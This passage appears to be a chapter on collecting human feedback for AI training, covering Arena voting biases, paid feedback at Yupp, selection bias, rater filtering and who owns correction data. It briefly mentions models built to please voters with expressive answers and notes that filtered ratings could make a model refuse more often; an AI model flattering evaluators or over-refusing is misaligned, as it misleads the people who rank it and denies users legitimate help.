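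Like random clicking by annotators, random votes shrink every lead but should mostly preserve the order if there are enough votes. The model that rose five places with 10% random votes had fallen two places with 5%, which looks like chance reshuffling models with similar scores. The three models together appeared in under a tenth of the votes, so their scores were already uncertain. Arena had collected two million votes by then, and its established models were probably safer than these results suggest, though a new model with few votes may not be. Hostile votes are more dangerous however many votes have been collected, because they all push the ranking in the same direction.

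Nobody knows how many votes are careless, and Zhao and colleagues couldn't estimate it. Counting disagreements won't reveal the number, because careful people disagree too. Zhao and colleagues asked four committed computer science students to rate answers to open-ended questions, with clear guidelines and no time limit. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, the students never got above 0.27, and on some questions of quality their agreement was below chance. Filtering out people who disagree would therefore remove careful voters as well. Zhao and colleagues thought it more promising to compare each person's overall ranking of the models with other people's, or to ask voters for their reasons.

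Arena has since added several safeguards:

- In September 2025 it began removing votes from people with statistically anomalous voting patterns, aiming at those who vote arbitrarily.
- In January 2026 it applied its filters for poor-quality data and for answers that give away a model's identity more consistently. Rankings barely changed.
- Its policy of April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model joins the ranking.
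- Arena also publishes the best and worst rank each model could plausibly have, so readers can see when a difference of a few places means little.

In March 2026 Arena began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into contests between two models, for users who hadn't come to vote. It found that these users favoured the answer on the left, and also models from the same company as the one they had been using. Arena doesn't say how large either bias was. Haste probably explains some of the left-hand bias, since a user who wants to get on with her chat can click the first answer she sees.

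Arena corrects for the first bias by adding an advantage for the left-hand answer, h, to the usual formula:

P(left answer wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a − h))

Here a and b are the scores of the left and right models. If h is 0.2, the left answer wins 55% of comparisons between equally good models, and the correction stops those extra wins from raising the left model's score. This removes the bias on average, but it can't recover which answer a hurried user would have chosen with more care.

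TTS Arena, a site for comparing synthetic voices, tries to prevent careless votes. The site says voters must have an account at least 30 days old and listen to enough of both clips before they can choose. Listening takes voters a few seconds, and the two requirements probably reduce the number of votes the site receives.

Careful voters can still prefer a pleasing answer to a useful one. In 2025 Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 model on Arena, where it reached second place. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that users soon noticed the public version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers that had done well. Arena's policy now requires developers who want an early listing to confirm in writing that they will release the same model they tested. This prevents developers from switching models after testing, but they can still release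 a model designed to please voters.

### Free access, credits and cash

A company that wants more feedback from users can reward them for it, commonly by offering free use of a model in return for data. WildChat offered free access to GPT models to people who shared their conversations, and it became a public research collection of a million chats. Copilot Arena, which the team behind Arena launched in November 2024, gave programmers free models inside their code editor. In return, it logged their usage and collected their votes (Willison, 2025). Arena has grown into a business and, according to its *FAQ*, supports itself by selling evaluations based on feedback.

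Free access rewards people for using the model, whether or not they judge it well. One advantage is that people who come for help with their own work ask real questions. Liu and colleagues found that requests in WildChat were generally better than those in LMSYS, where many people came to test the models. But the two sites attracted different people and differed in other ways, so the terms of access may not explain the difference in quality.

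Yupp, which opened to the public in June 2025 with $33 million from investors, tried paying users for their judgments. Users compared answers from hundreds of models and earned credits for saying which answer they liked and why. They could spend the credits on more AI use or exchange them for money. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), better feedback earned more credits.

Tom's Guide's *This AI chatbot pays per prompt* estimated that a motivated user could make $10 to $20 a week, up to a limit of $50 a month. An annotator paid the job-board median earns about $50 in an hour.

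Yupp's reward scheme gave users only a weak reason to be careful with their feedback. Make Tech Easier noted that they could accept the default feedback options instead of writing their own, and that the reward came as a scratch card. Bankless complained that credits arrived sporadically. *Investing in Yupp*, by the investor a16z crypto, had predicted that users would get incentives and developers would get trustworthy data.

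If luck has a large effect on the reward, users can't easily tell that careful feedback pays better. Suppose careful feedback raises the average value of a scratch card from 8 cents to 10, but individual cards typically vary by 15 cents either way. A user would have to scratch hundreds of cards of each kind to notice the difference.

Payment may also have changed what people asked. Bankless praised Yupp for capturing genuine preferences during real use, but the Tom's Guide tester advised readers to look for prompts that challenge the models, such as coding and logic puzzles, because feedback on those tended to earn more. A user who follows this advice may judge the answers honestly, but she doesn't need them, so she loses the main advantage that users have over annotators.

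These reasons for doubt don't show that the data was bad. No one seems to have published a comparison of Yupp's rewarded feedback with unrewarded feedback, or of cash rewards with credits. Yupp could have made one by offering different rewards at random and including some pairs of responses in which one was obviously better.

Yupp announced in March 2026 that it was closing and, according to Infinity Compliance, would return its remaining money to investors. In TechCrunch's *Yupp.ai shuts down less than a year after launching with $33M*, the founders blamed weak demand, which they attributed partly to how quickly models had improved. AI labs were also hiring experts for feedback by then, which fits the growth of brokers such as Mercor. Yupp's failure suggests that ordinary users' opinions had become harder to sell, but it doesn't show that its users were careless or dishonest.

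## Whose judgments are missing, and how do incentives decide it?

The terms a company offers affect who gives feedback as well as how carefully they give it. Some people never sign up because the pay is too low, some leave before the project ends, and some are removed for failing quality checks. If these people would have judged differently from those who remain, the feedback no longer represents the model's users.

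Suppose a company invites 1,000 tenants to compare answers, and half of them prefer short answers, including many who have little time. Tenants with little time are less likely to accept the work, more likely to leave if the training is unpaid, and more likely to fail a check that penalises long pauses.

| Stage | Prefer short answers | Prefer long answers | Share preferring short |
|---|---|---|---|
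| Invited | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| Accept the work | 150 | 250 | 38% |
| Stay to the end | 90 | 200 | 31% |
| Pass the checks | 72 | 180 | 29% |

If the company invites 10,000 tenants instead, it gets 2,520 people rather than 252, but still only 29% of them prefer short answers. The margin of sampling error falls from about six points to two, so the company becomes much more confident in a figure that is still 21 points too low.

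### Does paying more bring in the missing people?

Higher pay could help if it attracted people who would otherwise have said no. Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues (2021), in *Selection in Surveys*, tested this with a survey about work during Norway's first COVID lockdown. Norway's national statistics agency drew a random sample of 10,000 adults and invited most of them to answer online. Each person had a randomly assigned chance, from zero to 10%, of winning a prepaid card worth about $110. The agency has earnings and employment records for the whole population, so the researchers could compare participants with everyone else.

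Participation rose from 45.7% among people with no chance of a prize to 51.6% among those with a 7% or 10% chance, but the sample became less representative. Before the lockdown, the average adult earned $3,096 a month. Participants with no chance of a prize had earned about $570 more than average, and those with the best odds about $930 more. After the lockdown, 58% of participants with the best odds had a job, compared with 57% of all adults before it. Comparing those two figures would suggest that employment had held steady, when it had fallen by seven points.

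About 32% of the people who took part only because of the prize had been furloughed or lost their jobs, compared with 3% of those who would have taken part without it. These estimates are rough because few people took part because of the prize. The same method estimates that 102% of them had a job before the lockdown, which is impossible. Still, the gap in job losses is too large to be due to chance. The two groups didn't clearly differ in age, gender, schooling or immigrant background, so quotas on those characteristics wouldn't have revealed this difference.

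The usual repair, giving more weight to answers from groups that are scarce in the sample, didn't solve the problem either. Participants with the best odds overstated job losses by 2.1 percentage points, and the error grew to 4.6 points after Dutz and colleagues reweighted the answers by age, gender, schooling and immigration status.

Reminders changed the sample in the opposite direction from money. Dutz and colleagues explain this by distinguishing people who see an invitation and decline from people who never see it. More money may persuade people who would otherwise decline, but it has no effect on people who never see the offer. A statistical model that allowed for both reasons for not taking part gave estimates closer to the truth than the standard corrections.

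This survey shows that a company can't assume its sample has improved just because more people agreed to take part. It doesn't show that higher pay usually makes a sample less representative, because it was one survey in a very unusual month and even the best odds were worth only $11 on average.

### Running the same test on annotators

A company could copy the experiment by randomly offering people either $20 or $50 an hour to do the same comparisons. If the two groups' judgments differ, the pay rate is affecting the feedback.

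But the difference might come from effort rather than from who signed up. Effort wasn't a serious concern in Norway, where 98% of answers about applying for unemployment benefit matched official records, with little variation between the prize groups, but annotators may well read more carefully for $50 than for $20. To separate the two effects, the company could advertise both rates and then pay $50 to everyone who accepts. Any remaining difference would come mostly from who accepted, though the surprise raise could also affect effort a little.

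A harder problem is that a broker can invite only people who have registered with it, whereas Statistics Norway could invite anyone in the country. A tenant who has never heard of the broker won't appear in either group. The company also has no official record of what tenants prefer, so it could detect a bias without knowing which rate gives more accurate results.

Companies that don't want to vary pay could look at how many requests each person needed before replying. *A Nonresponse Bias Correction using Nonrandom Followup* (2024) offers a survey correction that needs less data than methods based on randomised payments.

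### Volunteers, quotas and national samples

Volunteers supplied the feedback in OpenAssistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Such unpaid work presumably appeals most to people already interested in AI. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) classes the contributors to OpenAssistant and to an early Anthropic dataset as unrepresentative.

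PRISM used quotas to recruit 1,500 paid, English-speaking crowdworkers from 75 countries (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024). They held 8,011 conversations with chatbots and gave 68,371 ratings. Two groups of 300 matched the British and American censuses on age, gender and ethnicity. The other 900 came from 33 country studies, or about 27 people per study, far too few to show opinion in any one country. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *PRISM-X* that the sample still leaned towards White, Western and English-speaking people.

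Two years later, Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 of the participants, from 52 countries, for a session that paid £12 an hour. A panel with so few members from each country can lose countries quickly. Of those who came back, 32% now used chatbots daily, up from 5%. Their broad wishes had changed much less. When shown what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences, although some may have been reluctant to disown their own words.

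The participants then compared four versions of Llama without knowing which was which. In 32% of comparisons, they preferred the opening response from a version that Kirk and colleagues had trained on everyone's PRISM ratings and adapted to the individual participant. They preferred a version trained on the same ratings without the individual adaptation in 28%, and the original model in 22%. The fourth version, which received a description of the participant in its instructions, did worst, even though it ran on a much larger model for some participants.

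Although personal training added so little, the experiment can't show whether people want much the same things or how much missing groups matter, because it had no version trained on a narrow group of people for comparison. Much of the improvement also came from longer responses. Another reason for caution, from Zhang and colleagues, is that PRISM's participants had little choice between values.

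Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests in a local language and picked the best of four responses to each. One response was a Llama model's normal answer, and the researchers had chosen the other three to express different values, such as religious tradition, secular reason or a balance between them. In every country, choices clustered around the balanced position, but a substantial share of people leaned clearly in each direction. A single "national preference" would therefore misrepresent many people.

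The 21 language models in the study were much more alike. Their English responses leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and matched only 41% of people's preferences. That figure may overstate the mismatch, because the main analysis left out every case where someone chose the Llama answer, and those people may have been content with it.

If all the responses an annotator sees express the same values, she can't show that she would have preferred something else. For example, a grieving user who would find comfort in a religious message can only choose the least bad response if all of them are secular. Zhang and colleagues found that about 15% of sets of four responses to the same request included one with traditional values. When they asked a model to write four responses representing diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. Recruiting religious annotators would achieve little unless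 the responses they choose from also became more diverse.

They used this method to build Community Alignment, a collection of 233,319 comparisons by people in the same five countries. The sample is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity in each country. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of responses, so developers can see how opinions differ. People explained their choices in 44% of cases. The collection has much more data per country than PRISM, but it leaves out most of the world.

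### How much cultural variety reaches the model?

A developer can collect varied judgments and still train mostly on other data. *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label 5.6 million pieces of training data and user conversations for cultural content, such as a festival, a local custom or an opinion about Brexit.

| Data | Typical use | Share with cultural content |
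|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Early training on web text | 65% |
| Dolci Instruct | Teaching a model to follow instructions | 12% |
| UltraFeedback | Training on preferences | 18% |
| OpenThoughts | Training in reasoning | 0.8% |
| PRISM | Training on preferences | 50% |
| ShareLM | Real conversations with chatbots | 24% |

Sahu and colleagues describe this as a funnel in which cultural content shrinks as training goes on. The decline isn't steady, since the preference data had more cultural content than the instruction data. The comparison with web text overstates the decline. The researchers labelled whole web pages but only the prompts in the later datasets, and a long page has more chances to mention something cultural. They also took up to 10,000 pages from each smaller language, which gave those languages far more weight than they have on the web.

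Real conversations with chatbots are a better comparison. About 24% of them had cultural content, which isn't far above UltraFeedback's 18%. The reasoning data has a low share mainly because nearly 90% of it is mathematics. But subject matter doesn't explain everything, because even within the humanities and arts, the share fell from 88% in the web text to 49% in the instruction data and 36% in UltraFeedback.

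Cost probably contributes to this. A program can grade a mathematics answer for almost nothing, while a question about a Nepali festival needs someone who knows the festival. Adding languages isn't enough by itself. Sahu and colleagues found that extra languages brought in more places but soon stopped raising the overall share of cultural content.

The labels describe what a prompt is about, not who judged the response. UltraFeedback could have as many prompts about festivals as PRISM and still contain no human judgments of the answers, because an AI supplied all its ratings.

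### What happened when researchers removed inconsistent raters

Quality control can remove opinions along with mistakes. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed inconsistent raters, 18.6% of harm verdicts reversed, but the details of their study make that figure less alarming.

The ratings came from Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, who had 100 people on Prolific score 150 requests to an AI from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximum harm). Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the requests into themes such as self-harm and privacy. For each rater and theme, they calculated

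inconsistency = variance of her scores within the theme / variance expected in a random set of her scores

A result near 0 means she gives similar scores to everything in the theme. A result near 1 means her scores vary as much within the theme as across all requests. The researchers split the raters into a more consistent and a less consistent half. They then repeatedly drew five people from each half, and from the whole group, and called a request harmful if most of the five scored it above 50.

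Using only the consistent half of the raters, as a company would, changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests, or 11.3%. Using only the inconsistent half changed it on 11. The published 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two, 28 out of 150.

The 13.2-point shift in average ratings needs a similar correction. It is the gap between the two halves, so removing one of them would move the overall average by only about half as much.

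A bigger problem with the measure is that a careful rater can look inconsistent. A rater who scored every self-harm request 90 and every privacy request 20, regardless of what it asked for, would have an inconsistency of zero. Another who read each request and gave scores of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 within both themes would have an inconsistency of about 1, the same as if she had answered at random. Li and colleagues deliberately wrote requests ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, so a good rater's scores should vary within a theme. The filter may therefore have removed some raters who were judging each request and kept some who were judging only its topic.

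Li and colleagues also chose mostly borderline requests, aiming for 64% to fall in the middle three of 11 levels of harm. Small changes in who rates such requests can easily flip the verdict, so a company with more clear-cut data would probably see fewer reversals.

Even so, the filter changed which opinions remained. The consistent raters judged requests more harmful on average, so a model trained on their ratings would probably refuse more often. Age, gender, politics and other traits explained almost none of the inconsistency. As with the Norwegian survey, a company could confirm that its sample was still demographically balanced and miss the change in opinion.

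### Telling error from disagreement

There is a good case for filtering out some ratings, because they are worthless. In PRISM, one person gave the same chatbot greeting scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which someone had scored identical responses at least 15 points apart, and in 25 of them they saw nothing in the content that anyone could plausibly have an opinion about. Some of these people's scores may have varied because PRISM often showed several responses together, and a greeting can look worse beside a better one. Even so, a developer could probably learn nothing useful from the three scores.

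Keeping careless ratings doesn't protect minorities either. Suppose 10% of tenants prefer answer B, and a fifth of the ratings are random clicks. B will win 18% of the comparisons, so the company will think the minority is almost twice its real size. Removing the random clicks would give a more representative result.

The case against filtering is strongest when a company removes people for disagreeing with others. Suppose 100 raters judge contested questions of tone, and 80 share one taste, 15 always have the opposite taste, and five toss a coin. A member of the majority agrees with a randomly chosen colleague 82% of the time, a coin-tosser 50% of the time, and a sincere dissenter only 17% of the time. If the company drops the 15 people who agree least, it loses every dissenter and keeps every coin-tosser. Peer payments can penalise honest dissent in much the same way, but a filter removes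 it altogether.

Self-consistency checks would do better in this example, because they would tend to catch the coin-tossers and pass the dissenters. They also cost little. Ghafouri and colleagues calculate that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a project costing $5,000. They suggest several ways to interpret what a company finds:

| What the company sees | Likely explanation | Suggested response |
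|---|---|---|
| Very different scores for the same simple item | The rater has no real opinion | Drop the rating or give it less weight |
| Different scores when only the wording changes | She is forming an opinion on the spot | Improve the question and treat the answer cautiously |
| A high score for an obviously failed response | She misread the task or wasn't paying attention | Fix the task or screen raters |
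| Stable scores that differ from other people's | She sincerely disagrees | Keep the rating |

These are judgments about likely causes. A rater who follows a shortcut or misunderstands the question can also give a stable score. Asking raters for a short explanation, as Community Alignment often did, could help distinguish those cases.

Patterns in who disagrees can also help distinguish real differences in judgment from carelessness. Li and colleagues found that people who had seen more abuse online tended to rate requests as more harmful, while men, liberals and more educated people tended to rate them as less harmful. Carelessness alone wouldn't produce that pattern unless some groups were more careless than others. But traits such as these explained only about 2% of the variation in scores, or 7% when the researchers allowed for combinations of traits, compared with 27% for features of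 the requests. Someone's education and politics therefore don't help much in predicting how she will score a particular request. Even so, a workforce made up mostly of graduates could make a model slightly more permissive.

Removing the items that people disagree about, rather than removing people, has its own problems. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 students on a computer science course judged 720 pairs of responses, with two students judging each pair. They scored each response from one to five, and separately chose the better response in each pair and said how much better it was.

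Dropping the most disputed 13% of the direct comparisons raised agreement from 0.43 to 0.72, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Dsouza and Kovatchev take this as a sign that the remaining data is of high quality. But some of the gain is automatic, because the filter removes disagreements that lower the score.

When the same students judged the same responses in two formats, only about a quarter of the items that caused strong disagreement in one format also did so in the other. Most of the disputed items weren't hopelessly ambiguous, so a company that deleted them would lose questions that people might have agreed on if they had been asked differently.

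Some disagreement will remain however the wording changes. A developer can keep both views if the model can adapt to its user, but when one safety rule has to apply to everyone, the developer, a public assembly or someone else must decide whose view prevails. Nobody should let a quality filter settle this unnoticed. To check whether one has, a developer can train one reward model on all the ratings and another on the filtered ones, then ask a new representative sample of people to judge the cases where the two models disagree. Ghafouri and colleagues haven't done this, and they say it is still an open question whether filtering produces a better reward model.

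## Does owning the corrections change what people contribute?

A developer can train one model after another on a correction long after the person who made it has stopped work. A lawyer who corrects a chatbot's answer about deposits gets paid once, if at all, and if later models do part of her job, she has helped to build her own competition. Experiments suggest that some people share less once they know this. There is no good evidence yet that owning their corrections would make people judge more carefully.

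What she could own is the *correction signal*, the information in her correction or judgment that a model can learn from. Owning it can mean any of four things:

- *Legal title* makes the record her property.
- *Permission to use* lets her decide whether a developer may train on it.
- *A share of revenue* brings her money when the record, or a model trained on it, earns some.
- *A right to withdraw* lets her stop the developer from using it in future.

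People often have one of these without the others. The right to withdraw is also limited, because deleting a correction doesn't remove its effect on a model that has already learned from it.

### Who holds the rights now

Workers on Mechanical Turk keep none of the four. *What do crowd workers think about creative work?* (2020) quotes Amazon's agreement with them, under which all ownership rights pass to the buyer as soon as a worker does the task, and the worker waives moral rights, such as any right to credit. Contracts at the big brokers may be worded differently, but a developer paying $50 an hour for judgments has little reason to accept less than full ownership.

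Employees in the United States also generally have no explicit legal rights over data about their work, according to *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025). Their employer owns the copyright in what they produce on the job, and state privacy laws often exclude employment data. Unions can negotiate exceptions. In 2023 the Screen Actors Guild won a clause that stops studios from training AI avatars on film recordings without consent.

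Chatbot users have more rights over their conversations than over their ratings. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), a user owns what she types and what the model replies, and OpenAI may train on both unless she opts out. But OpenAI may use her feedback "without restriction or compensation". Its *Europe Terms of Use* allow it to use feedback only to provide and improve its services, also without payment.

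OpenAI gives business customers a stronger promise about conversations but a similar clause about feedback. *Alex Karp was right* (Fish, 2026) quotes OpenAI's commitment not to use a customer's content to improve its services unless the customer explicitly agrees. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, the business terms let OpenAI exploit any feedback without restriction or compensation.

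| What OpenAI receives | Who owns it | May OpenAI train on it? | Does the supplier get paid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A consumer's conversation | The consumer | Yes, unless she opts out | No |
| A consumer's feedback | Not specified | Yes | No |
| A business customer's conversation | The customer | Only if the customer agrees | No |
| A business customer's feedback | Not specified | Yes | No |

A correction's legal status can therefore depend on where a person enters it. If a lawyer at a client firm types "that's the Scottish rule" into the chat, her message is probably protected content, but if she presses thumbs-down and writes the same words in the comment box, they are probably feedback.

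Reasoning models write out intermediate steps that customers pay for but often can't see. Fish, who runs a software company, also argues that the agreements don't make clear who owns those steps. He has no evidence that OpenAI trains on them.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, treats ratings similarly. Its consumer terms, as ConductAtlas quotes them, let it store the whole related conversation when a user presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and it may train on that conversation even if the user has opted out of training. Until September 2025, Anthropic trained on users' chats only if they opted in, and it then switched to an opt-out, according to *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025). Its terms from before the switch already exempted feedback from its promise not to train on private material.

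This rule gives people who value privacy a reason not to rate. Suppose the tenant opts out of training because she discusses her debts with Claude. She can complain in the chat without losing that protection, but pressing thumbs-down removes it for the whole conversation. If many users know this, ratings will underrepresent those who care most about privacy, though most users probably don't know it.

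According to CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone*, the social network X's terms allow AI training on users' content, which includes their prompts in the 2026 version, and describe access to the service as "sufficient compensation".

### What people did when they learned that their records could train AI

Cullen and colleagues tested whether knowing that AI can learn from recordings of employees at work changes what workers are willing to share. In early 2025 they recruited 1,039 employed Americans through Prolific and randomly showed each person one of two videos, both about two minutes long. Both videos described AI handling customer calls, expense reports and slides, but only one explained that AI can learn these tasks from such recordings.

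The researchers then asked people how willing they would be to share what they know with their employer. These are the shares who were unwilling:

| Request from the employer | Saw the ordinary video | Learned that records can train AI |
|---|---|---|
| Document your work in detail | 9.7% | 14.0% |
| Accept more monitoring | 19.5% | 24.2% |
| Record a demonstration of your skills | 12.2% | 14.7% |
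| Share personal messages about work | 18.2% | 23.9% |
| Share your personal AI prompts about work | 17.9% | 24.0% |

Averaged over the requests, refusals rose by about a third, from 12.8% to 17.2%, though most people in both groups still didn't refuse. The increase is too large to attribute to chance, but documentation is the only request with a clear result on its own.

More of the informed group also said they would avoid systems such as official chat channels and shared folders if their employer monitored them (23% compared with 18%). They were hardly more likely to say they would do worse work, and the overall change in behaviour at work wasn't statistically clear.

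People gave up nothing by giving these answers, so the researchers also asked about answering surveys, which everyone in the study did for money. They asked whether participants would let them use that day's answers to develop an AI that answers surveys. About 95% of the uninformed group agreed, compared with 92% of the informed group. The researchers then asked what people would charge for a 100-minute survey to train such an AI. The uninformed group wanted $49 on average and the informed group $63, but the amounts varied so much that the gap could be chance.

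The researchers told a random half of the participants that if their price was too high, the researchers might use other people's data instead. With this reminder, people who didn't know what their data was for asked for $37 on average, and people who did know asked for $4 more. The reminder lowered prices by more than learning the data's purpose raised them.

A later draft, dated March 2026, added an experiment with real money. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI* summarises the experiment, which offered 971 people on Prolific a $10 bonus for sharing their past survey data with the researchers. Of those who had learned that such data can train AI, 41% declined, compared with 25% of the others. The informed group was also less willing to take future surveys at their usual pay.

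This is much stronger evidence than the stated intentions, since refusing cost people $10. Their reasons are less clear. Cullen and colleagues attribute the refusals to concern for future earnings, but the 2025 video that explained AI training also told people that employers routinely collect their keystrokes, mouse clicks and calls, so some may have refused because they disliked being watched. A quarter of the uninformed group also refused, perhaps because an offer of $10 for old survey answers looked suspicious.

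Information also changed opinions about ownership. Half of the uninformed group agreed that employers should own the by-products of work, such as recordings of how people do it, and 6% strongly disagreed. In the informed group, 11% strongly disagreed.

Cullen and colleagues then described three policies to the informed group. Individual ownership, which would let each worker refuse or sell the use of her own data, was the most popular. The 2025 draft puts support at about 70% in the text and 64% in a chart. About 46% liked collective ownership, where colleagues decide together, and the same share liked a ban on using work data for AI. Few people were willing to pay for any of these policies. On average, they would have given up 2.1% of their salary for individual ownership and 1.1% for collective ownership.

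The experiments measured whether people would hand over expertise or survey answers, not whether they would compare two chatbot responses more carefully, and 72% of the 2025 sample managed other people. The closest evidence on annotators is a Communications Workers of America survey of US data workers, in which 52% believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs and 36% believed they were training it to replace their own. Workers who believe this have a motive to hold back, but the survey can't show whether they do.

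### Why a worker might hide what she knows

Cullen and colleagues use a two-period bargaining model to explain why withholding knowledge can be rational. The firm and each worker first agree on a wage, and the worker then decides how much of her knowledge to use where the firm can record it.

Suppose her full knowledge produces $100 of work a day, and she and the firm split it equally. She earns $50. The firm then trains an AI on this year's records, and next year the AI can do $60 of her job without her. Hiring her now adds only $40 to what the firm would get anyway, so her half is $20. In general, her wage next year is

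γ × (θ − α)

or zero if the AI is better than she is. Here γ (gamma) is the share she can win in bargaining, θ (theta) is the value of her full knowledge, and α (alpha) is the value of what the AI can do in her place.

Sharing everything this year will therefore cost her $30 a day next year. Hiding what she knows takes effort, such as keeping notes off the shared drive or taking a client's call on a private phone. She will hide enough to protect her wage if she would rather make that effort than lose $30 a day. The firm can't forbid this in her contract because it doesn't know what she knows.

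Her decision depends on what her colleagues do. If they have already taught the AI most of what she could, hiding her records protects very little of her wage, so she may as well share them. If they are all hiding theirs, sharing hers would lower her wage more.

In an extreme case, everyone loses. If hiding knowledge has no direct downside for workers and the AI never outperforms them, they all hide everything. The firm gets no AI and, in the model, no work that year, because knowledge that a worker hides from the record is also missing from her output. That assumption is unrealistic for many office jobs, where people can do good work without documenting it. It fits annotators better, since their recorded judgments are the work.

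### Why selling your own data may not help

Individual ownership removes a worker's reason to hide what she knows. If she can forbid the firm to use her records, she no longer loses by making them valuable, and she may gain. But the records give her little bargaining power if the firm can get the same information from someone else.

Suppose a firm can build a system worth $100 from either of two workers' records. If one worker refuses to sell, the firm can build the same system from the other's records. Neither worker's records add anything to the other's, so the firm pays them both nothing. If the two bargain together, they can both refuse and leave the firm without a system. Splitting the $100 equally with the firm then gives them $50, or $25 each.

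This result assumes that each worker bargains separately and expects the other's deal to go through, which economists call *Nash-in-Nash* bargaining. It also depends on the overlap between the records. If the firm needed both workers' records, either worker could block the system alone. Each would then get $50 by bargaining separately, leaving the firm with nothing, and bargaining together would halve their income.

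Preference judgments usually overlap a lot. Suppose 1,000 annotators create a reward model worth $1 million, and its value grows with the square root of the number of annotators. Losing one annotator would reduce its value by about $500. If each bargains alone and gets half of the value she adds, she earns about $250, and together they earn about $250,000. If they bargain as a group and get half of the total, they earn $500,000. An annotator with rare knowledge is in a better position to bargain alone, because the other 999 can't replace her.

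The same logic applies to wages. The next table gives each worker's daily wage in the second year if at least three equally skilled workers have interchangeable records and nobody hides anything. As before, each worker produces $100 a day without AI and bargaining splits the gains equally.

| Arrangement | AI can do $60 of each job | AI can do $120 of each job |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | $50 | $50 |
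| The firm owns the records | $20 | $0 |
| Each worker owns her records | $20 | $0 |
| Workers own the records together | $50 | $60 |

An AI that can produce $60 of output doesn't raise total output, because the workers are still better at the job. The firm benefits only because the AI makes it less dependent on each of them. Owning their records individually doesn't protect the workers, because if one withdraws hers, the firm still has her colleagues' records and the same AI. Cullen and colleagues prove that even if these workers have all the bargaining power, they are worse off than with no AI, each earning $40 instead of $100.

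Collective ownership prevents this because a failed negotiation leaves the firm with no records and no workers. One worker's records no longer weaken another's position, so with a $60 AI the workers earn what they did before. If the AI is better than the workers, the total grows, and the workers share the gain with the firm.

Workers in the survey therefore preferred the arrangement that benefits them less in the model. They may have had good reasons, such as distrusting their colleagues or believing that their own knowledge was unusual.

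The conclusion depends on several strong assumptions:

- There is one firm, and workers earn nothing if they don't work for it. With rival employers, a worker could threaten to leave.
- Neither side can make binding promises about next year's wages. A long contract could remove some of the reason to hide.
- Workers' records replace one another at least partly, rather than being more valuable together.
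- The union has no internal conflict. It cares only about members' total pay, while a real one would have to divide the money between experts and beginners.
- The union controls every worker's data. If a third worker outside the group could supply the records for the $100 system, the other two would be back to nothing.

The last assumption is a serious problem for annotators, because a developer can hire other people through another broker or ask a language model to do the grading. A group of annotators could bargain well only if it had knowledge that neither the other people nor the model could supply.

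The model also leaves out the effort of judging carefully, which is the main difficulty with paying for judgments. In the model, sharing is effortless and hiding takes work, so an equal split of the money is enough to make everyone share fully. In annotation, careful reading takes more work than skimming. Ownership could give an annotator a reason to stop hiding what she knows, but under an equal split she would still have little reason to read both answers carefully.

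### Selling data through a marketplace

*Should We Treat Data as Labor?* argues more broadly for paying users, because they have less incentive to contribute when companies treat their data as free. Two experiments in *Data marketplaces can increase the willingness to share social media data* support this for willingness to share. In each, Alizadeh and Gilardi (2025) asked 1,250 Americans on Prolific to donate or sell their archives from X.

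In one experiment, some people could only donate their archive to researchers, while others could sell it to a single researcher or through a marketplace with many buyers. Being able to sell raised willingness to share by 12 to 25 percentage points over donating. Willingness was 6.8 points higher in the marketplace than with a single buyer. About 64% of people in the marketplace named a minimum price within the suggested range, which started at 25 cents and went no higher than $1.75.

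The marketplace changed potential income as well as ownership. A sale there required at least 25 buyers willing to pay the seller's price, so someone who asked for $1 could presumably expect at least $25 instead of $1. Given that difference in income, 6.8 points is a small effect.

The other experiment varied who was buying. People were 5.5 points more willing to sell to university researchers than to private companies, though that gap could be due to chance. Offering a tool that removed sensitive information made no clear difference.

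Participants thought they were making a real offer, which makes their answers more believable than ordinary survey answers. Afterwards the researchers told them that nobody would collect the data, so the experiments can't show how many people would have gone through with the sale. We can learn even less from them about quality, because the posts in an archive are already written, and wanting more money for them can't change how carefully the owner wrote them.

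### Paying annotators in shares of the model

*Worker-Owned Cooperative Models for Training Artificial Intelligence* (Sriraman, Bragg and Kulkarni, 2017) proposes that annotators accept lower pay in return for shares in the model they help train. The developer would spend less at the start, and the annotators would keep earning from a system that might replace them.

In a survey, Mechanical Turk workers said they would give up 25% of their earnings for such an investment. There were only 31 respondents, according to Co-op News' *Could Amazon Mechanical Turk workers own artificial intelligence technology?* Nearly half said they would give up some pay for a 50% chance of getting twice as much back, a bet that breaks even on average. They didn't have to make the bet, and many of them may have needed the money too much to take the risk. A 2016 study cited by Co-op News found that about half of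 Mechanical Turk workers made less than $5 an hour.

Shares give each person a weak reason to be careful unless the group is small. Suppose annotators hold 10% of a model in equal shares, and one of them does careful work that adds $1,000 to its revenue. She gets $20 if there are five annotators, but only 10 cents if there are 1,000.

They are also a risky form of pay, because a model's revenue depends on its price, its marketing and what rival developers release, and an annotator can influence almost none of these. Sriraman and colleagues acknowledge other unsolved problems, including how to find buyers for the models, finance training and pay workers fairly for their contributions.

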